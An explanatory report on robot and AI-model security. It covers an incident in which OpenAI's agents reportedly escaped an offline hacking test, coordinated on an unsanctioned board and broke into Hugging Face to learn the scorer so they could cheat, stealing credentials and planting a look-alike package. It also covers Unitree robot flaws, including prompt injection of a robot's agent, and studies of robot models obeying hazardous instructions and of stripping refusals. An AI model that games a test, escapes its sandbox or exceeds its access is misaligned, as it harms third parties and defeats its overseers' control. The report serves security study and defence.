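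On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI-driven attacker had broken into part of its production systems. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents, AI models that can run commands on a computer. They had escaped from an environment that was meant to have no internet access, where OpenAI was giving them a hacking test called ExploitGym. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could cheat.

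The agents got in by uploading datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secret files and then run commands while processing the data. This was the same kind of weakness as pickle's, in a different format.

OpenAI's technical report has the fullest account of what the agents reached. They ran code on 41 production servers and got full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. They went from a single server to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

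They also altered one private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but nobody merged or released it. They wrote to public datasets to pass commands to the captured servers and to store private data they had taken. Neither company has reported any change to a model's weights or to recordings that others would train on.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps, and had verified that its published software packages were clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test. According to the timeline, no other public models, datasets or packages were affected, which means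 SmolVLA and LeRobot were not.

The evidence is weaker for the models than for the packages, because Hugging Face described verifying only the packages. The value of its finding of "no evidence of tampering" depends on how much tampering its logs would have shown. Wijk and colleagues didn't independently confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, because checking them was outside their scope. Still, OpenAI and Hugging Face worked from different records and reached compatible conclusions, and Hugging Face had little reason to protect OpenAI.

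The intrusion does show how much a robot owner depends on one website. With one added setting, LeRobot 0.6.0 can train a model on computers rented from Hugging Face. It uploads the owner's recordings if necessary, runs the training and publishes the finished model on the same site. An owner who does this relies on Hugging Face for the base model, the recordings, the training and the finished model. The agents were looking for information about a test, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a saboteur would do with similar access. It is also unclear from the reports whether the agents could have overwritten someone else's model.

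An attacker might be able to use exposed credentials instead of breaking into Hugging Face. One of the agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. With such a credential, an attacker may be able to replace a model in the account with an altered one. Anyone who then downloaded the latest version would get the altered file under the name they trusted.

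The agents tried a similar substitution inside OpenAI, whose test computers got their software from an internal store of copied outside packages. The agents got the store to save their own package under a trusted package's name, so a later request for the trusted package could have delivered theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had used the agents' package. A robotics laboratory that keeps its own copies of public models would have to protect those copies too.

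Schneier, a security writer, said that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. The intruders came from an American laboratory, and the proposed rules on where robots are made would not have affected them.

### Malicious uploads

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported a more conventional attack on Hugging Face's users. Someone had published a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool, with a script that downloaded an information-stealing program onto Windows computers. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *SCC-CAM-2026-0295* (2026), a security bulletin based on coverage of HiddenLayer's findings, the attack shared infrastructure with a campaign on the JavaScript package site npm that used names resembling those of genuine packages. The bulletin describes the attacker's identity as unconfirmed.

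The fake tool had nothing to do with robots, and no publicly documented malicious upload appears to have targeted robot owners. But a program that steals passwords works just as well on a computer connected to a robot arm, and a thief who found a Hugging Face credential there could publish altered models in the owner's name. A fake robot model wouldn't look odd, because Hugging Face already hosts a benign copy of SmolVLA under the original's name.

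### Code execution compared with a model backdoor

The LeRobot flaw gave an attacker much more direct control than a planted trigger would, but over fewer robots.

| | Running code through the LeRobot flaw | Planting a backdoor in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Little, once a demonstration was public; finding the flaw took expertise | Little for crude sabotage; much more for a precise movement or a trigger that lasts through retraining |
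| Reach | Only computers that run an affected version and that the attacker can contact, but potentially everything on them, including files, cameras and motors | Any robot that runs the model, even offline, but only its movements and only when the trigger appears |
| Stealth | Leaves network connections, running programs and sometimes changed files | Leaves nothing but altered numbers, and the failures can look ordinary |
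| Repair | Update the software or turn off the server; after a break-in, also rebuild the computer and change the passwords | Switch to a trusted model, or retrain the model once the trigger is known |

The two routes require similar levels of skill. Bühler and Schutera disabled a SmolVLA arm by editing three recordings, which is hardly harder than running a published demonstration. The routes differ more in how much control they give the attacker. Someone with code on the robot's computer can choose the movement and when it happens, and can see through the camera whether anyone is near the arm, while someone who has planted a trigger has to wait for it to appear.

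How much harder a model backdoor is to detect than an ordinary intrusion depends on how well the victim monitors its systems. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion because its automated monitoring connected several unusual signals, and its investigators then recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. Few owners of a $130 robot arm have anything similar, so a careful intruder on a home computer might also go unnoticed.

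An attacker who got in through the LeRobot flaw could also replace the owner's model with a backdoored copy. Updating LeRobot would not remove that copy, so after a break-in the owner needs to download the model again as well as repair the computer. Signed models would make the swap easier to detect, and keeping the server off untrusted networks would make the break-in harder.

An attacker who wants to take over a particular robot soon would do better to run code on its computer, if that computer is exposed. A backdoor better suits an attacker who wants to reach many robots through one popular model, or to reach robots that never connect to a network. Attackers have broken into a model-sharing site and used it to distribute malicious software, but no one has documented a backdoored robot model outside research. This suggests that defenders should begin with the software, though some backdoors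 may have gone unnoticed, since they don't necessarily leave evidence as intrusions do.

### What openness contributed

The LeRobot flaw supports part of the case for open software. MITRE's record credits the discovery to someone outside Hugging Face, and anyone could read the code to check that he was right. Owners did not have to wait for Hugging Face to fix the problem, since they could stop using the server or rewrite that part of it themselves. An open model also helped the defenders in July. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model, on its own computers.

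The same case shows that public code does not guarantee a quick fix. The flaw was public from February and a working demonstration was public by April, but Hugging Face's planned fix was still scheduled for the July release. In the meantime, an attacker could learn from public sources how to exploit the current version. MITRE's record also links to a proposed change to LeRobot's code, numbered immediately after the first report of the problem. If that was a fix, the delay was in reviewing and releasing it, which takes the maintainers' time however many people can read the code.

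A closed product might have hidden the flaw for longer from both attackers and owners, and there is no comparable closed product to show whether it would have been safer. Openness helped most with discovery. It protected owners who followed the disclosure and acted on it, but left the others more exposed until they updated. That delay may become more dangerous. OpenAI predicted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had used in July. Such models could help attackers turn a published flaw into a working attack faster and help maintainers write the fix faster, but owners would still have to install it.

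## Known ways to take over robots, and whether they show intent

The LeRobot flaw was in software that owners choose to install, whereas a robot dog or humanoid comes with firmware already installed. Researchers have studied the firmware of Unitree, the Chinese maker at the centre of the debate in Washington, more closely than that of most other makers. Since March 2025 they have shown several ways to take control of its robots, including over Bluetooth and through the company's cloud service. This is good evidence that outsiders can take over the robots, but nobody has shown that Unitree or the Chinese government planned the vulnerabilities. The Go1 robot dog comes closest to showing intent, because somebody installed its remote access on purpose.

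### Remote access in the Go1

In March 2025 Makris and Finisterre published evidence that the Go1, a robot dog Unitree sold to consumers, ran a remote-access program that its documentation never mentioned. The program, CloudSail, started whenever the dog did, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!). People normally use CloudSail, a commercial service from Oray, to reach industrial equipment remotely. It creates a direct tunnel between two machines, even when a router would block an incoming connection. Anyone with a valid access key could take control of the dog and then reach other devices on its owner's network. Unitree did not ask owners whether they wanted the service.

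According to the advisory, Unitree was first warned on Twitter in December 2023 about a suspected but unconfirmed backdoor. The full disclosure came on March 21, 2025, and Unitree cancelled the known key two days later. But the program stayed on the dogs, and the tunnel would work again if Unitree issued another key, so AHA! advises owners to disable it.

The US agencies behind the July 2026 listing cited a "potentially" pre-installed backdoor in robot dogs, which appears to be this one. The advisory leaves little doubt that the program was pre-installed, which is hard to explain as an accident. Its purpose is less clear. CloudSail is an ordinary remote-support tool, it appeared under its own name in the dog's list of running programs, and the dog's computer used a standard username and password. An engineer could have set this up to help customers with broken dogs, or someone could have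 done it to watch those customers.

### UniPwn

Makris and Finisterre called their September 2025 Bluetooth exploit UniPwn. During setup of an affected Unitree robot, the owner's phone sends it the name and password of a Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Unitree encrypted these messages with the same keys in every robot, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could send valid messages to all the others. To pass the identity check, a sender only had to encrypt a fixed word with those keys.

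The robot then passed the Wi-Fi name and password to a program with root access, meaning full control of the operating system. Nothing checked that the text was only a name and a password, so an attacker could include a command and the robot would run it.

UniPwn worked on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The US vulnerability database, NVD (2025), traces the firmware of all Unitree's models to one codebase, MIT Cheetah, named after a robot developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The shared firmware explains why one flaw affected so many models, but doesn't mean MIT introduced it. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) places the flaw in a Wi-Fi script stored among Unitree's own modules.

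Unitree's replies were inconsistent. The researchers first wrote to the company in May 2025. According to AHA!, Unitree indicated in July that a fix might take years. IEEE Spectrum reported that the company then stopped responding. On September 29, nine days after the public disclosure, Unitree said on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. On October 7, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

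### What the G1 reported to Unitree

That September, *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) described the data that a G1 sent to Unitree's servers. The team intercepted the data inside the robot, just before its software encrypted it, because encryption would have hidden the contents from anyone watching the network.

They recorded for ten minutes on September 9. The G1 sent a message of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds, so the recording can contain only two or three messages. Each one included the battery's condition, the robot's tilt, joint readings, a list of running services, and the load on the processor and memory. The connections opened within five seconds of start-up and reopened automatically after an interruption.

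The reports contained no sound or pictures. The G1 has microphones, a camera and a laser scanner, and its software can stream video, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their limited inspection did not confirm surveillance through these sensors. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, a longer paper by the lead researcher (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), is less careful, and its abstract lists audio and visual data among the information that the robot transmitted.

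The traffic figures are also inconsistent. The longer report gives a delivery rate of about 1.03 megabits per second to the main server, which would add up to about 77 megabytes in ten minutes. But it also says that the robot sent that server 187,378 bytes during the recording:

187,378 bytes × 8 bits per byte / 600 seconds ≈ 2,500 bits per second

This average is about 400 times lower than the stated rate, which may describe short bursts. At 2,500 bits per second, the connection couldn't have carried live video, and even a phone call normally needs more. The calculation doesn't cover the robot's chatbot, which had a separate connection to another server.

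Unitree says in its developer documentation that the G1 connects to the cloud "only after user authorization". The company describes the operating data it collects as "not involving privacy" and says its server doesn't collect or analyse the video it relays. The captured reports look like the fault-detection data the documentation describes, although a record of when a robot moves could reveal something about a workplace. The claim about authorisation is harder to accept, because Mayoral-Vilches found no request for consent and no way to opt out.

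Both accounts could be true if Unitree counts registering a robot in its app as authorisation. A researcher could test this by switching on a new, unregistered G1 and watching whether it sends reports.

The study places the servers in China, but the settings file that Mayoral-Vilches recovered lists one server for China and a "global" one for everywhere else. An internet address doesn't always show where a machine is. Unitree has since said that its robots' data stays in the United States, and one ten-minute recording from 2025 can't confirm or refute that for robots sold there today.

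Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which develops the security AI that both papers recommend as a defence, so he has an interest in making the threat look large. The captured messages are still direct evidence of what this robot sent, but they don't fully support his descriptions of the G1 as a "trojan horse".

### Control through Unitree's cloud

UniPwn required an attacker to be near the robot, but in December 2025 Qu, Xu and Xiao of the security company Darknavy reported in *Skynet Starter Kit* that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. According to heise online's *39C3*, they put Unitree's sales of the G1 at more than 50,000. They also gained root access by giving instructions to the robot's built-in AI agent, a technique called prompt injection.

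An attacker who controls a robot's operating system may also be able to control its movements. In a demonstration described in Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and, at his command, rushed towards the reporter swinging its fist. Xiao explained that the attacker first gains remote access, then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly.

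NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in Unitree's updates. Attackers could obtain the key material that protected the update files and use it to alter a file that the robot would still accept. The weakness appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling in February 2026. Attackers would still have had to get the altered file onto the robot, and at the time there was no publicly documented way to do that without the owner's knowledge.

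### The August 2026 flaws in the G1

Security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and found two ways to gain root access. In one, the attacker starts on the robot's local network. The robot's chatbot let people upload documents for it to draw on but didn't properly check where it saved them. An attacker could place a program in a folder that another part of the robot trusted, then tell the robot to run it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 8.7 out of 10.

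The other starts over Bluetooth. Any nearby device could request an encrypted copy of the robot's secret key, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. But the service decrypted the key for anyone logged in to a free account, whether or not they owned the robot, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026).

With the key, an attacker could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings to make it join a network they chose. Another flaw, in the program that handled Bluetooth messages, then gave the attacker root access. The program set aside a fixed amount of memory for a message but didn't check its length, so an oversized message could overwrite the neighbouring memory and make the program run the attacker's command.

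Unitree handled these reports much better than it handled UniPwn. It fixed the ownership check in its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, and he called the collaboration close to ideal. However, VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists the G1 EDU's firmware versions up to 1.5.2 as affected and names no corrected version. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that, as of August 28, no accessible guidance from Unitree had identified a firmware release that fixed either flaw.

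The cloud fix stops a stranger from using a free account to unlock someone else's G1. At the time of the disclosure, owners could still recover the keys to their own robots, so a previous owner might keep access if the key doesn't change when the robot is sold. The fix also doesn't block the route through the local network.

### Access, spread and real attacks

Reports about these flaws often describe armies of infected robots, but the published tests are much smaller.

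| Case | What the attacker needs | What researchers demonstrated | Spread to another robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 remote access | A valid key | Control over the internet | None reported |
| UniPwn | To be within Bluetooth range | Root access; the published demonstration rebooted the robot | Described as possible |
| Darknavy's cloud flaw | A G1 connected to the internet | Takeover of the G1 | None reported |
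| Laflamme's network route | Access to the robot's local network | Root access | None reported |
| Laflamme's Bluetooth route | To be within Bluetooth range; before the cloud fix, any free Unitree account | Root access | Tested on two robots in one room |

OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that in a test at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, a hijacked robot used short-range wireless to infect another that was not connected to any network. Disconnecting a robot from the internet therefore isn't enough if its Bluetooth or other radio stays on.

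One robot can thus infect another, but nobody has published a test with a large group. Walls, distance and differences in firmware could slow the spread. A walking robot could carry the infection beyond Bluetooth range, and AHA! imagines an attacker steering a captured robot towards others.

No public source documents a criminal or government attack on a Unitree robot using any of these methods. In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classified exploitation of the Go1 flaw and of UniPwn as proof of concept (CIRCL, *CVE-2025-2894 (GCVE-0-2025-2894)*, 2025; GCVE, 2025). CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) notes that Laflamme's Bluetooth flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. An academic review quoted by Mayoral-Vilches also found no major public attack on a humanoid.

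These sources could easily miss a careful intrusion, because an attacker who only wanted to listen would have no reason to make the robot move.

### Similar flaws in other makers' robots

Other makers' robots have had similar flaws, so the flaws alone are not a reason to suspect something particular to Unitree. Darknavy also took control of a robot dog from Deep Robotics, another Chinese maker, in an hour. In April 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in the system that directs TUG robots, which carry medicine and linen around hospitals and are made by Aethon, a company based in Pittsburgh. An attacker who could reach the system over the network needed no password to control the robots, and CISA rated the worst flaw 9.8 out of 10. Aethon released fixes.

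Five years earlier, Davide Quarta and colleagues had taken over an industrial robot controller made by ABB, a Swiss-Swedish company. They showed that an intruder could make the robot's arm less accurate or give the operator false information about the robot's state. Mayoral-Vilches describes what they found as "firmware backdoors and authentication bypasses", which are also the main complaints against Unitree.

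The American and European cases make carelessness a plausible explanation, but they don't show that every maker is equally careless. Researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable, Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum. They will probably find more flaws in a humanoid that costs about $20,000 than in one that few laboratories can buy, even if the two are equally secure. For a fair comparison, the same team would have to spend the same amount of time testing each robot.

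Unitree's slow response to UniPwn was not unusual. Mayoral-Vilches cites a review that found that robot makers left flaws unfixed for several years on average. He rates the G1's security above the industry's usual standard, but his comparison table is hard to trust. It lists the G1 as having no secrets built into its software, although he had found the same encryption key in every unit.

### Deliberate access or careless engineering

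Makris told IEEE Spectrum that it was "equally bad" whether Unitree was creating such vulnerabilities "on purpose" or through "sloppy development". The difference matters to a buyer deciding whether to trust the next update, though it may not to someone whose robot a stranger has already taken over. A company can correct carelessness by hiring better engineers, but if it is adding vulnerabilities on purpose, it can hide them better in the next update.

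UniPwn looks more like carelessness. A key shared by every robot is a poor choice for a secret entrance, because anybody can extract and use it. Such a key would also expose robots in China. Unitree's robot dogs have drilled alongside Chinese soldiers, according to Kharon, a company that sells business-risk data. Any of those dogs that ran the affected firmware would have had the same flaw.

Unitree's uneven protection of the G1 also fits this explanation. Mayoral-Vilches could not fully break the encryption on the robot's settings files, despite more than 500 attempts at one part of it. Yet he found a private key for the company's cloud service where any program on the robot could read it. A company worried mainly about competitors copying its designs might well protect the settings files and neglect its customers' security. heise online reported that Unitree began building a security team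 only in 2025.

Laflamme found that the G1 he examined still mishandled Wi-Fi passwords, the kind of mistake behind UniPwn. Engineers seem to have repaired one problem without reviewing the surrounding code. The flaw could instead be a deliberate replacement for the way in that Makris and Finisterre had exposed, but that seems less likely because Laflamme's attack took a long chain of steps and months of work.

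An intelligence service might prefer a flaw that looks like a mistake, because the maker could deny responsibility. The difficulty with this theory is that it predicts the same evidence as ordinary carelessness. The effect of any new piece of evidence on the odds is:

odds of intent afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence if deliberate / probability if careless)

Suppose a buyer starts with odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance, that a given flaw was deliberate. Unitree's quick cancellation of the Go1 key hardly changes those odds, because a company would cancel the key whether it had been caught spying or embarrassed by a support tool. If the buyer thinks a deliberate plan is half as likely as a mistake to produce UniPwn's shared key, the odds for that flaw fall to 1 to 8, or about 11%. If the plan was to imitate a mistake, it would be about as likely as a real mistake to produce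 the shared key, so the buyer learns almost nothing.

This reasoning applies less well to the Go1, where somebody did intend remote access. The question there is why, and the most useful evidence would be records of who connected to which robot dogs. Support sessions should follow customers' complaints, while spying would concentrate on laboratories, police forces or military users. Unitree's internal requests for the feature could explain why it was there. Comparing dogs sold in China and abroad would also help, because a remote-access tunnel installed only on exports would be much harder to explain as a support tool.

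For the G1, the equivalent evidence would be recordings from many robots over weeks, especially in sensitive places. If a robot sent out pictures or sound when nobody had opened a video session, that would contradict Unitree's documentation. A fault could cause this, but not if it happened only at certain sites.

### What a deliberate lockout looks like

A dispute over Polish trains shows how specific evidence of intent can be. After an independent workshop serviced trains built by the manufacturer Newag, several would not start. The workshop hired members of the hacking group Dragon Sector to examine the trains' software. In December 2023, they said they had found code that disabled a train after it had stood for a long time at coordinates matching those of competing repair workshops.

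A programmer can leave out a password check by accident, but someone has to add a competitor's coordinates on purpose. The condition also suggests a motive, because the lockout would push operators to use Newag for repairs. Newag denied installing the code and suggested that others had tampered with the software. The coordinates are strong evidence that somebody wanted to disable the trains, but identifying that person requires a reliable record of who changed the software and when.

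None of the Unitree disclosures describes a condition that singles out particular targets. The Go1's tunnel started whenever the robot dog was switched on, regardless of its location, and UniPwn worked on any affected robot in range. A condition that singled out American military bases or a particular laboratory would be enough to change the assessment.

### Harm without a malicious maker

A criminal can take over a robot even if its maker didn't intend to make that possible. Laflamme said an attacker with root access to a G1 could spy through its camera and microphones, turn off its collision detection, or replace its AI models with backdoored ones. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so it could injure someone if its collision detection were off.

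A hijacked robot can also help an attacker reach other computers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI hacking agent on the G1's own processor. It mapped the robot's connections and prepared an attack on Unitree's servers. The servers rejected its anonymous login, and the researchers did not let it try the robot's own credentials, so it did not break in. But the same agent on a robot in a factory could examine the factory's network from the inside.

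Governments can exploit an innocent maker too. Any country's intelligence service can use a flaw that researchers have published. China's government can also, as Doshi described, order a Chinese company to use access it already has, even if its engineers created that access for repairs with no thought of spying. Under such an order, the company could use fault reports to learn when a laboratory is busy, or use its update service to install new software on selected robots.

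The Go1's tunnel would have given the same control over the robot dogs to a support engineer, a thief who stole the key from Unitree, or an official who obtained it by court order or secret demand.

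## Whether an untampered model can be turned to harm

A robot's owner can misuse it without a planted trigger, stolen key or software flaw. In tests published in 2026, several robot control models carried out dangerous instructions about as often as harmless ones. A cheap arm is still a poor weapon, because it is unreliable and reaches only across a table. People have armed robot dogs and drones, but no documented case is known to have involved a VLA model.

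### Why a robot model does not refuse

A chatbot can refuse a harmful request because a refusal is just more text. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) points out that a VLA model outputs only movements, so the closest it can come to refusing is to hold still or back away. The model's training rarely includes examples of either.

Developers usually train these models to imitate recorded demonstrations, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). That training rewards a close match to the recording, whether or not the movement is dangerous. If a model learns to put a ceramic mug in a microwave, the training doesn't teach it to treat a metal mug differently unless somebody demonstrated the difference.

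In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran six models, including SmolVLA and π0.5, 200 times each in a simulated kitchen with a blank instruction. Every model moved in every run, and five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of runs. SmolVLA rarely finished anything, but the stove was the first object its gripper touched in 198 of its 200 runs. The researchers also gave two versions of Nvidia's GR00T impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese", and the models completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs.

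The language-model parts of a VLA model may have represented harm more clearly before they were built into it. Karne and Balaji trained simple classifiers to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones using the models' internal signals. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a harmful instruction above a harmless one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. When the instruction implied the harm without stating it, the score was 0.99 for the model from which π0.5 was built and about 0.79 for π0.5 itself. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.97, so the original model's high score may reflect vocabulary rather than any understanding of harm.

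### What happens when the instruction is dangerous

The most alarming figures come from *ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on photographs of real robot scenes edited to add hazards, such as a knife near a person's hand. The models were also given instructions that would cause injury if followed. A response counted as unsafe if any of six predicted movement values exceeded 0.01 at any moment, and by this measure ten models had an "unsafe action rate" of 100%. No robot moved, and nobody checked whether the predicted movement would have hurt anyone. Models that predict movement even when given a blank instruction would probably score close to 100% whatever the picture showed.

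*SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models carried out dangerous tasks in simulation. These were ordinary LIBERO tasks with small changes that made them hazardous, such as having the robot put a metal mug in a microwave. OpenVLA carried out 84.7% of the hazardous instructions and π0.5 carried out 86.3%. Their success rates on normal tasks were 78.6% and 79.4%, so the hazards did not make either model less likely to carry out a task.

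A robot can also fail at a dangerous task through clumsiness, which could be mistaken for caution. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *HazardArena* by pairing each hazardous task with harmless ones that required similar movements. They fine-tuned π0 only on harmless demonstrations and ran it on a Franka arm, with 100 attempts for each instruction. They used a soft mannequin in place of a baby and safe substitutes for the dangerous materials.

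| Task on the real arm | Success, harmless version | Success, hazardous version | Hazardous version after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

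Before refusal training, the arm completed the hazardous tasks 86% as often as the harmless ones. The remaining gap isn't good evidence of caution, because in simulation π0 completed 33% of hazardous tasks but reached a point where the harm was nearly unavoidable in 61% of attempts. As training continued, the models got better at harmless tasks and also completed more of the hazardous ones. Better robot models may therefore be more dangerous when a malicious owner uses them, even if nobody trains them to do harm.

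Karne and Balaji studied tasks that are dangerous only because of the operator's purpose. They told π0.5 to do ordinary things in a simulated kitchen, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, and added a reason. The reason was harmless, implied a harmful plan such as making a dog sick, or stated one openly. Over 175 runs with each kind of reason, π0.5 completed the task 97.1% of the time with a harmless reason and at least 95.4% of the time with a harmful one. OpenVLA-OFT failed all 560 of its runs with a reason attached, but this doesn't show that it is safer. It failed with harmless reasons too, because its training instructions had never included an extra sentence.

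A company that runs the model for customers could screen their instructions with a separate text filter. The three main filters that Karne and Balaji tried caught 92–98% of instructions that stated the harm bluntly, but at most 6% of those that implied it. Human readers recognised the harm in 82% of the instructions that implied it. Better filters might close that gap, but a malicious operator could leave out the reason and just ask the robot to put cream cheese in a bowl.

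### Teaching refusal, and removing it

The last column of the table gives the results after Chen and colleagues added an equal number of refusal demonstrations to the training data. In these demonstrations, the arm approaches the object and then returns to its starting position. Hazardous completions on the real arm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and success on harmless tasks hardly changed. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in tasks whose safe and unsafe versions looked alike, which suggests the model had learned to recognise particular scenes more than danger in general.

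Yin and colleagues trained a model called WoG to output almost no movement in hazardous scenes. Its unsafe action rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67%, but its average success on one set of normal simulated tasks also fell, from 73.7% to 64.1%.

Telling the model to be safe works less well. A safety prompt cut OpenVLA's hazardous completions to 41.2% in Wen and colleagues' test, but also reduced its success on normal tasks from 78.6% to 67.4%. Some of that safety gain may have come from the extra words disrupting the model. When Jang and colleagues added "if no task is given do not move" to SmolVLA's instructions, the arm still moved, and its success on normal tasks fell from 75.5% to 1%.

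Wen and colleagues' own method monitors the model's internal signals for concepts such as "gasoline" and calculates a score:

risk = w₁|z₁| + w₂|z₂| + …

Each z measures how strongly a concept is present, and each w is a rating of that concept's harmfulness from 0 to 1. If the score passes a threshold, the software weakens the riskiest concepts before the model chooses a movement. The method cut hazardous completions to 7.8% for OpenVLA and 9.1% for π0.5, with little effect on normal tasks. It covers only concepts its designers thought to include.

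These defences can protect a well-meaning owner from a dangerous instruction, but they can't protect other people from a malicious owner. The owner can leave out the monitor or download a version of the model without refusal training. If only a refusal-trained version exists, the owner can fine-tune it on demonstrations of the forbidden task, using the same software as for any other task.

Experience with language models suggests that an owner could easily retrain a robot model to remove its refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, weakened a commercial model's safeguards. Robot models might be harder to retrain because demonstrations take time to record. A developer could try placing refusals in the parts of a model that fine-tuning barely changes, where hidden triggers last longest, but the owner could choose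 to retrain those parts too.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposed filtering dangerous material out of a language model's training data, so that fine-tuning has less dangerous knowledge to bring back. This seems less promising for robots. Chen and colleagues' models performed the hazardous tasks even though their fine-tuning data contained no hazardous demonstrations, because the tasks used ordinary movements. A developer can't filter out movements like picking up and putting down without making the robot useless.

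### What the model gives a malicious owner

A person already in the room can do most things a tabletop arm can, and do them better. An arm is more useful to an attacker who wants to be elsewhere or to repeat an act many times. Even then, the attacker could control it by hand over a network or program a fixed sequence of movements. A VLA model adds the ability to work unattended when objects are not exactly where expected, without the owner having to write a program.

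For now, unreliability limits that advantage. If a plan needed five independent steps and SmolVLA completed each at its 78.3% average, the chance of completing them all would be:

0.783⁵ ≈ 29%

A malicious owner may accept many failures if nobody is watching and the robot can try again after each one. But dropping a load often attracts attention or ruins the next attempt.

General-purpose language models may help an inexperienced attacker more than a robot control model does. In an experiment called Project Fetch, Anthropic asked two teams without robotics experience to control a robot dog, and let only one team use its language model, Claude. That team completed more tasks and was faster on average. The work included connecting a computer to the dog, reading its sensors and writing a program to move it.

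In a later test, which Anthropic described in June 2026, Claude did the programming itself. It got the dog behind a beach ball and knocked the ball back towards the start, but lacked the control to complete the retrieval. A researcher with more robotics experience managed the task, and Anthropic thought current Claude models very likely could too with more time and supporting software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its model's abilities, but this failure is useful evidence that connecting to a robot is much easier than making it act reliably on its own.

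Researchers have also made robots controlled by language models behave dangerously. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) attributes this partly to safety training that focuses on text and neglects actions in context.

### Arms, robot dogs and drones

The hardware largely determines how much harm is possible. The SO-101 arm that Bühler and Schutera trained placed a Lego brick correctly only about half the time. Such an arm could still knock over a hot drink or turn on an appliance, but only if someone had put the drink or appliance within its reach.

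Robot dogs can walk to their targets. *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* (Contreras, 2022) reported in October 2022 that videos were circulating of people who had put weapons on commercially available robots. A note dated December 1 on Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) describes a video of a drone delivering a Chinese company's robot dog with a machine gun on its back. These videos are evidence that a robot dog can carry a gun, but not that it can aim well or choose a target without a person. An armed robot dog doesn't need a VLA model, because a person can steer it by remote control.

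The clearest military use of cheap robots and open-source software was a drone attack by Ukraine's security service on Russian bombers and other military aircraft on June 1, 2025. It used small first-person-view drones, which a pilot can fly by watching video from an onboard camera. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which includes satellite images, found damaged and destroyed aircraft at four of the five targeted airbases. The attack on the fifth failed because munitions exploded on the way there. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* put the losses at a third of Russia's strategic long-range bombers, but that was an early figure.

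404 Media and Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) both report that the drones in the operation used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists. According to Chatham House, ArduPilot handled navigation and let the drones continue along their paths autonomously. Chatham House also mentions reports that Ukraine used AI to help the drones hit weak points on the aircraft they attacked, but says the full details are not known.

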